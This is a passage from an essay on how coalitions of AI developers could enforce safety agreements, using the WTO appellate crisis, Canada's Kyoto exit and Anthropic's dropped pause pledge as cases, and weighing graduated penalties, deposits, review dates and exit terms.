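| Who breaks the rules | Developers with small or inexperienced safety teams | Developers that could comply but gain most by cheating |
| When | Mostly after a rule changes | Mostly when a rival is close to a major advance |
| What they do next | Report the problem and ask for help | Hide it |
| What reduces breaches | Clearer rules and technical help | Better detection and larger penalties |
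| What happens as rules become more demanding | Compliance holds up if developers have the means | Compliance falls unless penalties grow |

Testing the last prediction requires knowing what each developer would have done without the rule. Embedded evaluators could record each developer's training and testing plans before the rule takes effect, then compare those plans with what the developer does. Without such a record, compliance figures are weak evidence of the rule's effect. For example, if all six signatories of the White House accord hire auditors on time, that may be only because the accord required little of them.

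### The WTO's missing judges

Trade is one of the best examples of enforcement that grew with the depth of cooperation. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing side could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, introduced more demanding rules and adopted rulings automatically. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the new obligations without stronger protection against cheating.

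The weak point in the WTO's process was the appointment of appeal judges. Losing governments could appeal to a standing body of seven judges, and every WTO member had to agree to each appointment. The United States, which had pushed for stronger enforcement in the 1990s, came to believe that the judges were exceeding their authority. It blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal, which required three.

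A government that lost a case could then appeal to a body that could not hear it. Because a ruling under appeal does not take effect, the government could avoid adoption indefinitely, even though automatic adoption was still in the rules. In 2020 the EU, China and several other members, but not the United States, agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, which restored the system for those who joined.

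This resembles the EU's deficit procedure, where a fine stands by default but the Commission can decline to recommend one. An AI coalition that makes penalties automatic also has to protect the steps that lead to a penalty. It could let inspectors and judges stay in office until their successors arrive, or have an outside body fill any seat that members leave empty for too long.

### Canada leaves Kyoto

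Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised that its average greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 would be 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Instead they were far above it. In December 2011 the Canadian government announced it would withdraw, and its environment minister said staying would mean spending about C$14 billion to meet the target. The treaty required one year's notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the target period ended.

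If Canada had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and missed its target, it would have had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. That penalty was already weak, because a country could ask for an easier target for the next period or refuse to accept one, as Canada had said it would. Canada avoided the penalty altogether by leaving. Other governments criticised it but did not punish it.

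Downs and colleagues' account fits this case better than the other explanations. The target demanded a real change, and Canada left when meeting it became expensive. Ambiguity doesn't explain the exit, because the target was a number, and neither does a lack of administrative capacity. Circumstances had changed, however, since Canada's economy was different from when it signed, and the United States, its main trading partner, had never ratified the treaty.

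The withdrawal was lawful, so a simple count of breaches would miss it. Chayes and Chayes note that withdrawing from a treaty may weaken the wider arrangement even when it violates no obligation. Measures of compliance with AI agreements should therefore count exits and loosened rules as well as violations.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause was unilateral, and no other party could enforce it. The company weakened the pledge before removing it in February 2026. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in something like an "extreme emergency". A later version allowed it to do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

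Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in a post about the change. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial did not show clearly that the risk was high. Second, politicians had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The post cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part.

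In place of the pledge, the company promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It kept its existing safeguards.

GovAI's analysts worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Such a release would have been a public embarrassment under the old pledge, but a report admitting high risk probably won't cause the same reaction. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. On balance, though, they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to acknowledge that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

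In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Rivals that draw the same conclusion will be harder to recruit into a coalition that depends on trust.

This case offers support to both sides of the compliance debate. Chayes and Chayes would expect problems like unclear thresholds and safeguards that nobody knows how to build. But Anthropic kept the safeguards it could provide at a reasonable cost and gave up the promise that could have put it behind its rivals, which is the pattern Downs and colleagues describe. The company's own account of a collective action problem is also closer to their view. Clearer tests would have removed the ambiguity, but a company certain it had crossed a threshold would still have had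 to fall behind its rivals to keep the promise.

### Designing for the first breach

A coalition can prepare for these failures in its founding agreement, for example by starting with small penalties and increasing them for repeated breaches. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found this practice in many communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation systems for generations. It limits the damage from mistakes. If false alarms occur independently in one round in ten, the chance of two in a row is about one in a hundred, so a coalition that saves its heavy penalty for the second consecutive alarm will rarely impose it on an honest member. Small penalties are also less of a burden to impose, so members are less tempted to forgive breaches.

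The drawback is that a member that cheats faces almost no penalty for its first breach. That is acceptable for a late incident report but not for a secret training run that could produce a decisive lead. The coalition should be able to halt such a run at the first alarm and decide on the penalty afterwards.

Deposits address renegotiation more directly, because the others can take an offender's deposit and keep cooperating. When cheating earns 92 and evidence is perfect, losing a deposit of slightly more than 60 deters as well as a six-round suspension, and the other members lose nothing. With one false alarm per ten rounds for each member, the deposit has to exceed about 67. An honest member then expects to lose 6.7 per round, more than half of the 12 it gains from cooperation, so deposits still need good evidence. Whoever holds the money must also be obliged to act on the inspectors' finding,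 or members will lobby for forgiveness.

Review dates help with rules that become outdated. Treaties that last usually have some way to adapt, and Chayes and Chayes describe several that let members change technical annexes by a vote instead of renegotiating the whole agreement. AI rules would need this more than most. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. A company can do that alone, but in a coalition the other members should have to approve a change, so that no member can loosen a rule just before breaking it.

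If the agreement lapses at its review date unless members renew it, that date can also act like the last round of a repeated game. Each member then has less to lose by cheating shortly before the deadline, and any member can threaten to block renewal. It is safer for the old rules to continue until members agree on new ones.

Finally, the consequences of leaving have to be severe enough that a member can't leave to escape a penalty. In the four-player game, an outsider gains 12 per round for as long as the other three remain careful. Forfeiting a deposit of 60 would therefore not deter a member that expected the others to remain careful for six rounds or more. The coalition would also need consequences that last, such as losing access to members' markets or chips. A notice period during which inspections and limits still apply would at least give the others time to respond. Kyoto's one-year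 notice period did little because Canada could carry on as it would have anyway.

These terms make membership less attractive to a cautious party. A party that sees a one-in-five chance of having to leave, and would lose 60 by leaving, will count an expected loss of 12 when it decides whether to join. The coalition could offer a less damaging alternative to leaving, such as a temporary exemption that a member can buy while inspections continue. Downs and colleagues think governments already set trade penalties low enough to allow occasional breaches when domestic pressure is intense. Selling exemptions would allow such breaches openly, and it could work for deadlines and reporting duties. But selling exemptions from limits on dangerous training would let the richest developer buy the lead that the agreement exists to prevent.
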